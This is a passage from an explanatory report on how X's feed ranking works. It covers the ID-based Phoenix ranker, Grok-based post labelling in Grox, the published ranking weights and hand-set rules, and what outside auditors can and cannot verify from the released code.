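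Almost all of the model is in those tables. The file with the ranking transformer is 3 megabytes, enough for about 750,000 numbers at the same precision. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, more than 400,000 times as many, and would not fit in the archive even at one byte each. So the small model can't contain the trained Grok-1. Its transformer has the same general design, but X trained its parameters on users' actions.

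Less is known about the production model. X says it has more layers and wider embeddings than the small model, and that it is trained continuously on live data, whereas the small model is a snapshot. X's May documentation doesn't include the full model's size. Antipov reported that X published the production training code and the software that serves the model in August, with artificial data and reduced settings for people who want to experiment. They still can't reproduce a real user's feed, because they would need the trained production model and that user's history.

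### Identifiers instead of text

The ranking model in the May release receives ID numbers for the user, the posts and the authors, together with a record of past actions and where in the app they happened. According to *x-algo*, the ranker "never reads your post", because it doesn't receive a post's text, images or video.

The small model is good evidence for this because anyone can run it. To add a post to the example user's history, a person enters the post's ID, its author's ID and the actions the user took, and there is no field for the post's text. If X changed only the text of a post, the model would predict the same reactions.

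Home Mixer fetches the text of every candidate post for jobs such as removing posts that contain a term the user has muted. This doesn't mean that the ranking model gets the text.

Engineers call this approach collaborative filtering. It predicts what a person will like from what people with similar behaviour liked, and it can work very well without any information about what a post says. If people who like a certain group of astronomy accounts also tend to like a new account, the model can recommend that account to others who like the group, even if it has no data on what the accounts are about.

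This evidence is strongest for the small model and the May code. X said in its documentation that the example code represents the model it uses internally, apart from changes that help it run at scale. If that is accurate, the production ranker didn't use text in May either. The August release is better evidence because it contains the production code itself, but neither Antipov nor *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says whether that code takes text as an input. Both describe a model that predicts reactions from a user's behaviour, and neither mentions a language model reading posts to make that prediction.

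The published ranker is Grok-based in its design, but it isn't the Grok that Musk said would read every post. A post's words can still affect the feed through Grox, which labels posts. Other parts of the system can use those labels to decide which posts may appear and how far they spread.

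## Where Grok language models read and label posts

On 15 May 2026, X first published code for Grox, the service in which Grok language models read and label posts. It added more code in August.

### What Grox produces

In its May notes, X describes Grox as a collection of classifiers and embedders, with an engine that runs them as separate tasks. The classifiers detect spam, categorize posts and check for violations of X's policies. The embedders calculate a vector from a post's content. According to StreamingMeme's *X's May 2026 feed stack uses Grok-1 and Grox for ranking* (2026), these vectors are multimodal, so they can reflect pictures as well as words. Two posts about the same volcano could get similar vectors before anyone had reacted to either.

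That would be useful for recommending new posts, but the May notes don't describe a link between Grox's vectors and Phoenix, which looks up its own embeddings by ID.

For each post, Grox can return a written description, tags, topic categories, a quality score, a score related to minors, and a score for "slop" (slang for low-effort material, usually made with AI). It can also record whether Grok may edit the post's image. The public code includes the names of these fields but not the instructions that define them.

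### How Grox checks a reply

Clayton Bax's *Demoted, but not labelled* (Onyx Digital Intelligence) traces Grox's checks for spam replies through the August code. If the person who started the thread or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers, a Grok model scores the reply from 0 to 3. Other replies go to an ordinary spam check. The scoring model named in the code is a small version of Grok 4, with a fast version of Grok 4.1 as the backup.

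Another check looks for coordinated spam. It runs only if the person who started the thread has at least 1,000 followers and the reply is at least two levels down. It skips replies from government accounts, accounts with a high reputation score and Grok itself. X's code records the reason for skipping small threads as "low blast radius". Spam under a little-read post reaches few people, so X saves the computing power. Bax pointed out that this gives people with small audiences less protection from this kind of spam.

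Grox gives the model the thread as a numbered list of posts, and the model returns the numbers of the posts it flags. Grox then applies three hand-written rules, discarding the result if the newest reply isn't among the flagged posts, if the thread's author has already answered the person who wrote that reply, or if the model flagged only one post. X wrote in its notes that the Grok-based transformer does "all the heavy lifting". That description doesn't fit this part of the system, although Bax accepted that X may have meant only Phoenix.

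When a reply fails either the scoring or the coordinated-spam check, X saves a ranking score of zero for it and normally adds a label too. Replies from government and high-reputation accounts never get this label, but the code can still give them a score of zero. Bax could not tell how often this happens.

### What a label does to a post

The harshest labels, such as those for violence or gore, keep a post out of the feed altogether. Others only hide it from people who don't follow the author, who make up most of the possible audience for an account with few followers. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) shows an example from the tool X released in August. Of the blogger's 383 posts in July, X had labelled two as possible spam, with the effect "Post hidden from recommendations to non-followers." The label's name includes "high recall", an engineering term for a detector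 designed to catch as many real cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

The file didn't identify the two posts, so the blogger couldn't check whether the labels were right. It also covered only the previous month. Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman of X had suggested people give the source code and their account data to a language model to find out what affects their reach. But without knowing which posts were labelled, the model could only produce a guess. The file contained counts of labels but no ranking scores, which supports Bax's argument that the tool cannot reveal when X has scored a reply zero without labelling it.

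Labels can also apply to whole accounts. In the December code, an account gets an adult-content label if X flags three of its five latest posts, and a label for replying to strangers within seconds lasts 30 days. Bax found that X can restrict a label to certain countries or viewers, give it an expiry date, or attach it to an experiment. X confirms in *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* that it constantly runs experiments that may limit the reach of some posts.

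Most of these penalties are older than Grox. X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 lists removal from search and from both home feeds, lower placement among replies, and blocks on liking or reposting. Grox lets X apply such penalties to far more posts than human moderators could read.

### How a post that fishes for replies loses points

X shares revenue with creators, so many people on X have a financial reason to fish for replies. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X began using Grok in July to remove accounts from the revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement. In the autumn, X extended this approach to the feed, where a label can cancel part of a post's score.

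Suppose someone posts "Name your favourite film and I'll follow you back". Phoenix has learned that posts like this from this author get many replies, so it predicts a high chance of a reply. A spam check in Grox reads the text and labels the post as reply bait, whatever the size of the account. Since the early December release, the post also gets a label for fishing for clicks. When X builds a feed, it looks up these labels for the 200 posts with the best chance of appearing. According to X, the reply-bait label means "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline."

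The loss can be large. The example below uses X's December ranking weights and invented probabilities, for a viewer and an author who follow each other.

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Points without labels | Points with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.708 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Reply | 5% | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Click | 30% | 0.274 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The labels take away 88% of these points. X doesn't remove the post or hide it from strangers, but the post now has to compete on likes and the other reactions Phoenix predicts. Similar labels cancel the points for shares.

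Outsiders can check some of these steps but not all of them:

| Step | What is public |
|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as fishing for replies | X withholds the model's instructions |
| Attaching the label | Code is public; X added it on 19 November, switched off, and had turned it on by early December |
| Looking up labels for the top 200 posts | Code is public and switched on |
| Leaving replies out of the score | X has published a description of the effect, but not the final switch |

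The penalty is probably active, since looking up 200 sets of labels for every feed and then ignoring them would be wasteful. But X could be collecting the labels to measure what the penalty would do before applying it.

### Whether Grok reads every post and every video

Musk said in October 2025 that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million items a day. The published code supports a weaker claim, that X has built checks that can run on posts from accounts of any size, though at least some of them skip large groups of posts by design. These exclusions don't disprove Musk's claim, because a reply that the coordinated-spam check skips may still go through another check. But they mean that "reading" a post can involve anything from one quick spam check to a full set of scores and topics.

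X may not always use Grok to read posts. For coordinated spam, the August code refers to a model with "Gemma" in its name, and Gemma is Google's family of openly available models. Bax said only that the code refers to the Gemma family, and hadn't seen the file that specifies the exact model.

X's May notes don't include figures for how many posts Grox processes or what this costs, but a rough estimate suggests that X can afford to run it on text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If X checked 100 million posts a day, at 1,000 tokens each including the instructions, it would process 100 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, this would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. Five checks per post would cost $100,000 a day. X could lower the cost by running small models on its sister company's computers.

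A model usually turns each still frame of a video into hundreds of tokens, so a short clip can take more computation than dozens of written posts. X could have the model process only a few frames and the soundtrack, but "watch every video" would then be a loose description. The May notes' description of Grox doesn't mention video.

Using Grok could also delay posts. TBPN Digest's *X overhauls recommendation algorithm* (2025) predicted that creators would wait longer for an audience because Grok would have to evaluate each post before the feed could show it. The December code looks up the bait labels while it builds a feed, so X could avoid this delay by showing a post before Grox labels it and applying the label later. The first viewers would then see the post before it was checked.

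The code gives the least support to the purpose of Musk's promise, which was to match people with posts they would find interesting. Most of the labels whose effects are public restrict a post or lower its score. The topic categories could help match posts to people, as they would in Custom Timelines, but matching in For You depends mainly on Phoenix and its record of users' past behaviour.

### The changes of October 2026

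Tom's Guide reported on 20 October that Musk had announced the next two changes to X's algorithm, which were also meant to improve its predictions of behaviour. X wants to predict more accurately how long a user will view a post and to identify posts that people read from beginning to end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained how it would roll out the new models or how much they would count compared with existing signals.

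Reading time is a form of engagement, as are the likes and reposts that both outlets contrasted with the changes. In May, X had already listed time spent on a post among Phoenix's predictions. A model can learn to predict it from users' behaviour without processing the post's text.

Ranking by both viewing time and completion could reduce the bias of using either alone. Viewing time favours long posts, including confusing ones that people have to read twice, while completion favours one-line jokes, which nearly everyone finishes. A long article that people read to the end does well on both. Reading time also provides data on the many users who never like or reply to anything, although someone may read a post to the end because it makes them angry.

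### Feeds that users steer by asking Grok

Musk also said in September 2025 that by November, or "certainly December", users would be able to adjust their feeds "dynamically just by asking Grok". According to Tubefilter's *What would happen if you could talk directly to the recommendation algorithm* (2025), this would be the first system of its kind. Most platforms have a button for seeing less of something, but it works on only one post or channel at a time and has limited effect.

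Six months after the deadline, X was still showing prototypes. In one that Bier posted on 25 June 2026, a user typed "More funny content, less politics" and Grok turned the request into adjustable sliders with a percentage for each topic, such as AI, science, gaming and sports. Bier said X had tried many versions of such controls but still had several problems to solve.

Roboin listed three open questions: whether people can express what they want from a feed through such controls, whether X could turn those preferences into a timeline, and whether X should still show posts about an earthquake or a terrorist attack to someone who had opted out of news.

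The translation step is hard because a request like "less politics" requires several decisions. Grok would have to classify a joke about a minister as funny content or politics, and X would have to decide whether to remove such posts or only lower their scores. In the prototype, the sliders at least let users see how Grok had interpreted their request. In June, X offered simpler controls, which let users add topic feeds through Custom Timelines or snooze chosen topics for 24 hours. Bier thought these features were useful mainly to power users.

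### The case for and against reading content

Phoenix has few past reactions to use when a post is new or its author has a small audience. A language model doesn't need them. It can recognise a clear explanation of a tax change from an account with 40 followers, so X can show the post to people interested in tax. It can also recognise reply bait, which a model trained on reactions tends to rank highly because it gets replies.

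The published system uses only part of this advantage. X tries out new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers on people who don't follow them, but the December code picks these posts by their early likes and shows them only to people who read the post's language. So a good post with no likes yet can still be left out, even if Grox has given it a high quality score.

A post's content is also only part of what people want from a feed. Bier said in June that the old algorithm had a direct source of posts that a user's friends had liked, and that X now showed less from friends of friends. He thought the current system could infer some of this, but that X needed to do more to preserve long-term relationships between users. Reading posts more closely wouldn't help much with that, because their text rarely shows how well the viewer knows the author.

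Nobody outside X can look up what the labels mean. X left Grox's instructions out of the August release to make the system harder to game. That concern is reasonable, since spammers could rewrite their posts until the model passed them, but withholding the instructions also stops honest users from learning what to avoid. According to *What's missing*, a list of gaps in that release, X also left out some rule files and replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99. X saves only the last 500 characters of any explanation the reply-scoring model generates for its score, so even an employee reviewing a complaint might see only part of it.

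Errors are hard to measure from outside, but X's corrections suggest that its reply labels were being applied to ordinary conversation. On 24 November, X stopped automatically labelling a reply as fast, AI-written or gibberish if the post it answered had mentioned the replier by name. In early December X extended the exception to people answering someone who had replied to them, though a week earlier one of its software tests had required that such replies not be exempt. Bax found that the code counts detections, malformed answers from the model and skipped labels, so X has at least some of the data it would need to publish error rates.

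The labelling model may also have political leanings. Tubefilter mentioned allegations that X had adjusted Grok to suit Musk's purposes. A change to Grok could make it label one side's insults more harshly than the other's without any edit to the public code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, called the published code "less transparent than one might initially assume" and pointed to the transformer that now controls the selection. The same concern applies to Grox. A researcher could test for political bias by comparing the labels on pairs of posts that differ only in the party they attack, but a proper test would require the exact model and the instructions that X withholds.

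## The published weights: what the ranking rewards

On 13 August 2026, X published the ranking weights for its Grok-based system for the first time. The January release had included the formula but not the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) noted. Without them, early readers spread rumours, including one of a "75x" boost for replies. That figure probably came from the 2023 code, where 75 was the weight for a reply that the author engages with.

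The formula still has the form it had in 2023:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The symbol Σ means the system adds up the results for every action Phoenix predicts. The weights are now very different, and X keeps changing them.

### The weights since August

Antipov, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) agree on the August weights wherever they overlap. Only Mick gives the December weights, though his August figure for "not interested" matches the figure in the other sources. A dash marks a weight Mick doesn't give.

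| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replies, if user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Replies to anyone else | 5 | – |
| Quotes the post | 5 | – |
| Sends it in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 | 4 |
| Shares it another way | 2 | – |
| Reposts it | 1 | – |
| Likes it | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicks on it | 0.4 | 0.274 |
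| Opens a link in it | 0.2 | – |
| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 | – |
| Each second spent viewing it | 0.004 | – |
| Visits the author's profile | 0 | – |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Marks it "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reports it | −234 | −234 |

X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times in the autumn, by 29% overall. It went to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two increases were exactly 10% each and the last was almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest that people at X set the penalty by hand, perhaps after an experiment, because a value learned from data would be unlikely to change that way.

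Mick presents this as a heavier penalty for "not interested", but whether it is heavier depends on which weight it is compared with. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would change nothing. X raised the weight for a like by 42% over the same months, so "not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December. Mutes, blocks and reports kept the same weights, so they fell 29% relative to a like. Compared with a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20, "not interested" became 29% heavier. The autumn changes therefore favored posts that earn most of their points from likes over posts that earn them from clicks.

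Viewing time counts for more than its weight of 0.004 suggests, because the formula multiplies that weight by a number of seconds instead of a probability. If Phoenix predicts that a user will spend ten seconds on a post, the post gains 0.04 points, as much as from an 8% chance of a like at August weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the effect in a real feed also depends on how the model scales its predictions. By December the formula also had a weight of 0.385 for clicking on a post and staying for at least ten seconds.

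A visit to the author's profile counted as much as 24 likes in 2023 but had a weight of zero in August. Mick reports that bookmarks also have a weight of zero and that none of the scores in the formula depends on hashtags.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

As in 2023, the weight for reports applies to the chance that the viewer will report the post, not to the reports it already has. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct them.

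According to that comment, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, then at August weights the like prediction adds 0.025 points and the report prediction subtracts 0.012. An average report prediction therefore cancels less than half of what an average like prediction adds. A post can lose far more if Phoenix predicts that a particular user is likely to report it.

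The weights are hard to read as a list of what X values because some actions are rare. Foreground Digital points to another comment in the code, in which X explains that the weights reflect both how much it values an action and how often users take it. In August, copying a link had a weight of 20 and liking a post had a weight of 0.5, so the two actions would have contributed equally to the average score if users liked posts 40 times as often as they copied links. Outsiders would need X's figures for how often users take each action to separate value from rarity.

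X also addressed the fear that an organised group could bury a post by reporting it. A negative reaction affects ranking only if X showed the post to the person in their home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. A group that opens a post from a link in a chat and reports it should therefore have little effect on the post's ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that such reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

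### Two posts compared

The example below uses December weights and invented probabilities for one user. Post A is mildly pleasant. Post B is more striking, and the user is more likely both to pass it on and to dislike it.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | 0.071 | 6% | 0.042 |
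| Click | 0.274 | 20% | 0.055 | 30% | 0.082 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.6% | 0.120 |
| Not interested | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 | 0.3% | −0.167 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.110 | | 0.031 |

Post B leads Post A by 0.245 to 0.166 before negative reactions. Those reactions take away 87% of Post B's points, leaving Post A well ahead. A feed that rewarded only clicks and shares would have put Post B first.

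This result depends on very small probabilities. If Phoenix's estimate of the chance of "not interested" were 0.15% instead of 0.3%, a difference of three people in 2,000, Post B would score 0.114 and overtake Post A. A model has few examples of rare reactions to learn from, so its estimates of them are probably among its least reliable, yet the weights give them a great deal of influence.

X's autumn changes to the weights lowered both posts' scores. With the August weights and the same probabilities, Post A would score 0.127 and Post B 0.094. With the December weights, Post A's score is 13% lower and Post B's is 67% lower.

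### The rules that X still sets by hand

The sum is not a post's final score. X said in May that it had removed all hand-made features and most heuristics, but its engineers still set many rules that change scores or move posts. The table lists the August rules.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Negative totals | Squeezes them into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts |
| New posts | Lifts one post from a small account to around 15th or 16th place |
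| Repeated authors | Lowers the score of each further post by the same author |
| Posts from strangers | Multiplies their scores by 0.75 |
| Variety | Selects from roughly the top 150 posts, with a penalty for similarity |
| Mutual followers | Adds 15 to the weight for a reply |
| Short videos | Gives no points for a quality view of a video under ten seconds |
| Advertisements | Moves posts so that advertisements appear beside suitable ones |
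| Brazil's 2026 elections | Keeps certain posts out of recommendations, under electoral law |

The rule for repeated authors uses two settings, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. The multipliers that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists fit this formula:

multiplier for an author's kth post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹

An author's first post in a batch of candidates keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. No post falls below 25%. Foreground Digital advises authors to space out their posts, because the rule applies only within a batch. Spacing helps less with people who open X once a day, since an author's morning and evening posts can land in the same batch.

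The discount for strangers' posts also applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, so these get the same multiplier as a stranger's post. X has written a much harsher version for new users, which was off by default in August. It would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001, leaving a feed made almost entirely of posts from followed accounts.

These multipliers can reverse the order that the predictions produce. If Post A in the example were the fourth post from the same stranger, its score would fall from 0.110 to 0.028. Post B, an original post from an account the user follows, would keep its score of 0.031 and rank above Post A.

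In August, the trial for new posts was limited to those less than a day old, with fewer than 1,000 views, by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000 but shortened the trial to a post's first two hours or first 200 views. Antipov noted that some of the August settings depended on which experimental group a user was in, so the rules may differ between users.

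The December code contains other rules that are switched off. One would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they got more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity", presumably because people often repost things that anger them without liking them. Another rule would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image.

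X's statement holds up best for Phoenix's inputs, which include almost no hand-made features. Its claim about "most heuristics" is plausible given how many parts the old system had, but it's harder to check without a full list of the old rules. The number of rules is also a poor measure of their influence, because a single multiplier on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow affects a large share of the posts in almost every feed. X has also kept adding rules since the summer, although Musk promised the opposite in October 2025.

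### The July change for mutual followers

Bier announced one of these new rules on 13 July 2026. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) described it as a boost for the posts of "mutuals", people who follow each other. Bier said X had noticed that the algorithm was missing data about mutual follows, so users saw fewer of their friends in their replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". He also expected the change to help groups form around shared interests.

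In the August code, when an original post comes from a mutual follower, the system adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5. The bonus doesn't apply to that person's replies or reposts. This is most likely the change Bier meant, although the headline *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) gave the impression that X would reorder the replies under a post.

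This could still produce the result Bier wanted. If X shows people more of the friends' posts they are likely to answer, more friends will appear in the replies. The bonus adds little to the score of a friend's post that is unlikely to get a reply. With a 2% chance of a reply, the reply prediction adds 0.40 points instead of 0.10, but with a 0.1% chance it adds only 0.02 instead of 0.005.

X had some of this data before July, in the mutual-follow scores that Machine Learning At Scale found in the May code. Bier may have meant that X wasn't using those scores in the ranking. Either way, a model trained on users' histories had not learned to favour friends as much as X wanted, and X corrected it with a hand-written rule.

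### Whether X has left engagement behind

Engagement counts play a smaller role in the ranking than they used to. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* reproduces part of the scoring function from early 2026. Each line multiplies a predicted action by its weight, and none uses the number of likes or reposts a post already has. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found the same in August. The 2023 formula also used predictions, so the change is in the model that makes them, whose documented inputs no longer include counts.

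Counts still affect the feed through rules outside the formula. The trial for new posts selects them by their early likes. Mick also found that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it. A post with 32 likes therefore has more ways to reach people than one with none, even if Phoenix would give both the same score. The "negativity" rule would compare reposts with likes if X turned it on.

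The ranking still centres on predicted engagement. All the weights in the table above apply to something a user might do with a post. The published formula has no separate term for whether a post is true or well written, or whether the user will be glad to have read it. Grok's labels can remove some of the points a post earns from predicted reactions.

X confirms in its notes that it also still trains the model on engagement. The March 2026 press reports were therefore wrong about both the predictions and the training, and at best partly right about counts.

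X has a better case if it is claiming that it now rewards a different kind of engagement. A like takes one tap, whereas someone who copies a link usually has someone in mind who would want to see the post. Between August and December, X cut the weight of a click from 80% of the weight of a like to 39%, which reduces the reward for a misleading headline. The penalties for unwanted posts are large enough to push a widely shared post down the feed, as they did with Post B. They also give users some control, because marking a post "not interested" teaches the model what to leave out.

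Some of this case predates Grok, because the 2023 formula that Narayanan analysed for the Knight First Amendment Institute already weighted negative feedback heavily. Forwarding is also a less reliable sign of quality than it seems. Mick found a check in the code for "copy link bait", so X evidently expects people to ask for forwards, although Foreground Digital argued that authors can beg for likes but not for a post to be copied and sent.

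The weights can also reward posts that start quarrels, because the formula adds points for a predicted reply whether it is friendly or angry. If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, a provocative post gains more from predicted replies than it loses from predicted "not interested" marks whenever Phoenix predicts more than about 11 replies for each mark. For an original post by a mutual follower, the threshold is just under three. People who enjoy arguing rarely have a reason to mark such posts "not interested", so the model may predict many replies and very few marks from them.

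## What outside auditors and regulators can check

An outsider who has the ranking weights still needs the trained model, the post's labels and the settings in force at the time to work out how the feed would treat a particular post. Researchers have rarely been able to examine a platform's own code for such details. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that examined source code, and that audit covered news apps. They describe their own November 2026 study of X as the first academic analysis of how the company built Grok into its feed.

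The findings of Bekavac and Mayer can't show how Phoenix treats posts today, because the two researchers examined older code. They used the repository that Twitter opened in 2023, as X updated it in September 2025. In that code, Phoenix was off by default and an older model called Navi ranked the posts. X published a rewritten system, x-algorithm, in January 2026, after Bekavac and Mayer had begun their work, and they did not analyse it. They kept to the older code partly because X's Help Center and transparency pages still referred to it, even though X had already rewritten it.

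### Working back from the finished feed

Bekavac and Mayer traced X's code backward from the finished timeline, because reading all 615,000 lines from the beginning would take far too long and would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. They first listed the parts that X's help pages and staff described as live or new, such as the Grok integration and the verification tiers. Then they opened the code that assembles the timeline and followed each part upstream to the models and data behind it. Each search ended either inside the repository or at something X hadn't published, which they call a dead-end.

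They also checked at each step that the running pipeline could reach the code they were examining. X's 2025 update left three old pipelines in the repository, which refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code doesn't define. All 36 appear in the July 2023 version and belong to code that the new feed never calls. Some control filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, so a reader who skipped this check could have mistaken unused code for evidence that X hides its competitors' posts.

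The two researchers graded each part by how much of it an outsider can inspect:

| Grade | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X runs it with | The discount on strangers' posts, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
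| III: interface only | A request to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer that comes back | The step that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV: opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

They then followed a single post through the system: a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for someone who doesn't follow that subscriber. About 35 sources can supply such posts, but settings outside the code decide which of them run. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a rule that anyone can read in full. An outside service supplies the author's verification status, and Navi, another outside service, predicts 15 kinds of reaction. Finally, the code applies a discount of 0.75 because the author is a stranger and another 0.75 because the post is a reply:

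0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

An auditor can work out that the reply keeps about 56% of its score if X uses the default settings, but not what the score was.

### The 13 dead-ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends on the path that the running feed uses, ten of them in the two least inspectable grades. The dead-ends include both ranking models and the values of 30 ranking weights. Those weights all default to zero in the code, so running the formula as published would give every post a base score of zero.

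The code also has an option, off by default, to multiply each weight by 1 + b, where b is a random number that depends on the user and the date. If X turned it on, the same post could get different scores for two users even if the model made identical predictions for both.

Outsiders cannot fully check how X chooses posts for extra distribution. Since 2023 an internal table has listed "evergreen" posts, and the 2025 update added new ways to find them, including one that works across national borders. These new methods were off by default, and posts in the main ranking still had to be less than 48 hours old. But X did not publish its criteria for calling a post evergreen or the process that fills the table. The video carousel in For You is even harder to examine because the release omits the entire product behind it.

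The most basic gap is that a reader of the code can tell exactly what its content filters would do, but not whether they are switched on or have ever removed a post. The code contains four filters that would remove posts Grok had labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence, all off by default. X sets the real values when the system runs, and they can differ between experimental groups.

### Grok's labels and the political leaning of posts

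When the Grok part of the 2025 code is switched on, the system attaches 13 pieces of information to each post. Five flag gore, adult content, spam, violence and low quality. The others are a slop score, a "sunny" score that X doesn't define, tags, a main topic, more detailed topic data, a field for text in images, a combined record of Grok's annotations, and the post's political leaning.

The values for political leaning include left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it. But the system can count how many left, right and neutral posts it serves each time someone loads the feed, and log the counts with that person's user ID. This logging is also off by default.

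Such counts have an innocent use, since a company would need them to check whether its feed favoured one side. The labels for Democrats and Republicans in the 2023 code served a similar purpose. But X can now have a language model infer the political leaning of any post. Bekavac and Mayer consider this close to processing political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The counts could reveal the politics of readers as well as of the people who post. Outsiders can't tell from the code whether X passed the counts to its advertising systems or used them to train other models. They also can't tell from the audit whether X kept the label when it rewrote the feed.

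Outsiders also can't check what Grok counts as "left" or "low quality", and the name of a category can be misleading. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which is told that certain websites are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Publishing the instructions would help auditors, but a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. In the 2025 code, X generates the labels once and stores them. An auditor reviewing a disputed label would therefore need the stored label as well as the model and its instructions.

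### Whether paying still buys reach

X had removed the explicit boosts for paying authors by 2025, but Bekavac and Mayer found several less direct links between payment and reach. Navi receives the author's verification status, which may raise or lower a post's score by an amount the code doesn't show. In the published code, push notifications still use a 2023 service that puts posts by paying authors first. The system that sets the ranking parameters also receives the reader's subscription status, so X could tune the feed differently for people who pay.

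A researcher with access to Navi could measure the effect of its verification input by scoring the same post twice, once with the checkmark and once without. This test would not work on Phoenix, whose documented inputs don't include verification. But Phoenix does get the author's ID, so if subscribers get more exposure elsewhere on X and collect more reactions there, it could learn to rank them higher without any rule in their favour.

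BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that if a subscription buys extra reach, X may be legally required to label the boosted posts as advertisements.

### What researchers missed in the January release

When X published its new code in January, it left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", although Twitter had published them in 2023. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. He objected that it gave the impression of allowing oversight when no real audit was possible.

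Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking feeds, wanted the trained model because he could not reproduce X's feed without it. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University asked for the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever its designers do afterwards.

A larger release could in principle meet those requests, but not Thickstun's other objection, that decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers can't fully understand. Gregor Wiedemann made a related argument in Leibniz-HBI's January statement. He wrote that a company that wants a political slant no longer has to write it into the code, because a model trained on users' attention will learn by itself that anger keeps people on the platform.

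This is a plausible account of how bias could arise, since Phoenix learns from reactions. But X's formula also penalizes posts that annoy people, and only measurements of real feeds can show which effect is stronger. Some of the criticism also misdescribed the older system. Wiedemann wrote that earlier code had directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, but the labels in question were used only for statistics. Lazzaroni described the 2023 ranking as a sum of actual likes and shares, although it already used predictions.

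### What the August release supplied

In August X published much of what critics had asked for, including the weights, the filters and the model's configuration. Slashdot noted that X released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it. The table compares the audit's 13 dead-ends with what is public about the new system.

| Missing from the 2025 code | Position since August 2026 |
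|---|---|
| Values of the ranking weights | Public |
| On/off switches | Many public, but not all |
| Navi | Phoenix does this job in the new system |
| Phoenix | Design, training code and a small trained version public; production model withheld |
| How Grok produces its labels | Much of the code public; instructions withheld |
| Definitions of the labels | Names of fields public; definitions withheld |
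| Scores for similar interests (SimClusters) | The new code still uses SimClusters; X withholds the live retrieval server |
| Reputation settings, topic IDs, evergreen table, evergreen video index, verification flags other than the blue checkmark, video product | Unclear whether the new code has equivalents |

What outsiders can check has grown most for the weights. Bekavac and Mayer had concluded that outsiders could see which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards, and anyone can now look that up. The improvement is smaller for filters, because outsiders know the order in which the filters run but not every rule or cutoff.

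According to the anonymous list *What's missing*, X also withheld the live search indexes that Phoenix uses to find posts, the store of who follows whom, and the code that builds a user's action history. It withheld the auction that selects advertisements too, although Musk had promised in January to publish the advertising code. The action history is Phoenix's main evidence about a person, so whether it includes a two-second pause, and how long it keeps that record, could change every prediction.

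Lazzaroni could now run the ranker with X's real weights, but not on a real person's feed. The training data that Foroughifar asked for is still private, as Twitter's was in 2023. Even if X published everything else, no one could tell from the code whether the app runs what the repository contains.

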